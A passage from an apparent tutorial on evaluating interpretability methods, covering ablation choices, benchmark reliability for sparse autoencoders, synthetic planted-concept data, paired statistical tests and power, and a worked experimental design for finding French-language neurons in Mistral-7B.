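The details of an ablation can also affect the ranking. Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025), in *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, found that scores for concept deletion in image models depend on the deletion method. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 5 and 7, with a mean of 6. Setting it to zero puts the network in a state that never normally occurs, so a large drop in performance may reveal little about what the neuron does. Replacing the activation with its mean changes it by at most 1.

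A metric can also favour a method that was trained to optimise something similar. Kumar and colleagues propose a measure of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reproduces the model's output, and a method that searches for concepts that maximise faithfulness. The method reduced error by at least 30% on their own metrics. This is an advantage for anyone who wants what those metrics measure, but it doesn't show that the concepts are better in other ways.

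Matryoshka Attribution raises the same issue, because Arora and colleagues trained it to preserve the logit difference, on which CPR is based. The gradient baselines used the same quantity, but they didn't search for sets of components that maximise it. This may partly explain why the method's lead was much larger in CPR than in compactness. A fair comparison therefore needs at least one metric that none of the methods optimised.

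Automated judges need checking too. Razdan and Balamurugan had a second language model score some of the same answers, and the two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.89. But on five pairs of answers about sycophancy, the matrix raised the trait by 18 points according to one judge's scores and lowered it by 10 according to the other's. Two judges can therefore agree about which answers are very sycophantic but disagree about small differences between methods.

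In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six tests from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. At some settings, two of them gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained. Different metrics' rankings of four SAEs with very different designs had an average correlation of 0.44. For similar SAEs, the average was 0.08, so the choice of metric largely determined which one looked best.

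He also ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. In the version of the single-feature probing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, two scores from single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Their main comparison on this test was 0.72 for trained SAEs and 0.69 for a baseline. If those scores came from single runs, the gap of 0.03 would be weak evidence either way about whether training helps.

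### Planted concepts

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building data for which they know the right answer. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. In their more realistic version, some directions were active much more often than others. Four SAE designs looked equally good by variance explained, at about 71% each, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

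Planted concepts can make a task unrealistically easy for one method, though. The directions in this experiment are active independently of each other. If a researcher compares activations with and without direction fᵢ, all the other directions contribute the same average to both groups and cancel. The difference in means is then

w = E[cᵢ]fᵢ

where E[cᵢ] is the average strength of fᵢ when it is active. Difference-in-means therefore finds the planted direction exactly, given enough labelled data. In the version where all directions are equally common, 1,000 examples per group would give a cosine of about 0.98. Natural concepts often occur together, and then w also includes parts of other directions, as with text length and beards in earlier examples.

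More elaborate artificial data, such as SynthSAEBench, include correlated features and features that are active only when a more general one is. Chanin also used these data to test the metrics themselves, by comparing a perfect SAE that contains the true features with damaged ones that have random weights or a shuffled decoder. A sensible metric should rank the perfect SAE above the damaged ones.

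Researchers can also plant a known answer in a real SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) makes two altered copies of each SAE to test ways of matching features between SAEs. The first copy reorders and rescales the features without changing what they do, so a good measure should still match them. The second copy keeps all the decoder's directions but moves the encoder's weights to different features. A measure that compares only decoder directions would find a perfect match, with a cosine of 1, even though the features now respond to different inputs.

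### Comparing methods concept by concept

Some concepts are easier to locate than others, whichever method a researcher uses. It is therefore best to subtract one method's score from the other's for each concept and analyse these paired differences. If their mean is d̄ and their standard deviation is s, the 95% interval over n concepts is

d̄ ± t × s/√n

where t is about 2 for 50 concepts. Suppose a new method improves AUROC by 0.02 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.08. With 50 concepts the standard error is 0.0113, so the interval runs from about −0.003 to 0.043. The result is compatible with no improvement, but also with one twice as large as observed.

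If the true gain is 0.02, an experiment with 50 concepts has only about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference. To raise this chance, called the power, to 80%, a researcher needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08/0.02)² ≈ 126 concepts.

Without pairing, the comparison would need far more concepts, about 880 in each of two separate groups if each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across concepts.

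These formulas assume the concepts are independent. Fifty concepts that include 20 programming languages contain less information than 50 unrelated ones. Thousands of test texts don't solve this, because they make each concept's score more precise but don't show how the method would do on other concepts.

A paper that compares a method with several baselines also has more chances to produce a false positive. Arora and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and so gives extreme values less influence. They then applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With three baselines and a 5% error rate, this correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. P-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.03 would all pass. The 12 combinations of task and model that Arora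 and colleagues tested aren't fully independent, because they include the same task in four models.

Methods that involve training also need several runs. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three random seeds each, and on several metrics a different variant scored best with each seed. A difference in means always gives the same result on the same data, so the equivalent check is to recompute it on a new contrast set.

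### A complete design for French neurons

Suppose researchers claim that a new attribution method finds the neurons for French text in Mistral-7B. The method ranks all the MLP neurons, and the researchers decide in advance to test the top 1,000.

The researchers start with 1,000 documents that exist in French, English, Spanish and Italian, which controls for topic and for what Romance languages share. They use 400 documents to rank neurons, 200 to choose settings and 400 for the final test, and they keep all versions of a document in the same split. Half of the test documents come from a source that doesn't appear in the other splits.

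Every method gets the same documents and the same number of settings to try. The comparators are:

| Comparator | How it chooses neurons | Explanation that a win over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets | 200 random draws with the same number of neurons per layer and similar activation sizes | Any similar neurons would have done |
| Activation size | Highest average size on French | The method mainly finds very active neurons |
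| Raw difference | Largest difference between the means for French and the other languages | Subtraction is enough |
| Standardised difference | The same difference divided by the neuron's standard deviation | Subtraction is enough once scale is corrected |
| Gradient times difference | The difference times the gradient of the prediction loss on French text | Ordinary gradient attribution is enough |
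| Linear probe | Largest weights in a probe trained on standardised activations | A good classifier already identifies the neurons |

For the main metric, the researchers ablate the chosen neurons by fixing them at their average activation on non-French text, then measure how much the prediction loss rises in each language. The score is the rise for French minus the average rise for the other three languages. If the loss rises by 0.60 in French, 0.05 in English and 0.20 in both Spanish and Italian, the score is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45.

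For steering, they set the same neurons to their average activation on French text while the model answers English questions, and measure how many answers are both in French and relevant. They choose the steering strength using questions about the 200 validation documents. The steering metric is especially important if the new method was trained to predict the effect of ablation.

Detection is a weaker test here, because word counts can identify French almost perfectly. The researchers can still report the AUROC of the chosen neurons' summed activations, alongside results for word counts and a copy of the model with random weights. An ablation score from the random copy would be meaningless, since that model can't predict French.

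For every test document, the researchers subtract each comparator's ablation score from the new method's. Suppose the new method scores 0.05 higher than the raw difference in means on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 across the 400 documents. The standard error is then 0.02, and the 95% interval is about 0.01 to 0.09. The researchers apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction across the six comparators. Its strictest threshold is 0.05/6, or about 0.008, which 200 random sets can meet because they allow p-values as low as 0.005.

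This interval applies to new French documents but not to new concepts. To claim that the method finds language neurons better in general, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with other languages and treat each language as one observation. If the expected lead is 0.08 and its standard deviation across languages is 0.16, they would need about 32 languages for 80% power. Related languages would add less information, so the real number is probably higher.

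It helps to write down before the test which result would support which claim. The paper on symbolic matching did this: it would keep its title only if the SAE significantly beat the random dictionary in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. For the French neurons, the rules could be:

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| No clear lead over the random sets | No evidence that the method located French |
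| A lead over the random sets but not over the two differences | The neurons matter for French, but there is no evidence that the method improves on subtraction |
| A lead over the differences but not over gradient times difference | The method improves on subtraction, but not demonstrably on ordinary attribution |
| A lead over every comparator in ablation | The method is better at finding neurons that this model needs to predict French |
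| The same lead across many languages | The method is better at finding language neurons in this model |
| A lead only in steering | The method is better at finding neurons that can make the model write French |
| A lead only in detection | The method is better at choosing neurons for a French classifier |

To claim that two methods are equally good, the researchers also need to decide how large a difference would matter. Suppose they choose 0.05, and the interval for the new method's advantage over the raw difference runs from −0.02 to 0.03. They can then reasonably call the methods equivalent for French in this model. If the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.12, the experiment was too small to determine whether they are equivalent.
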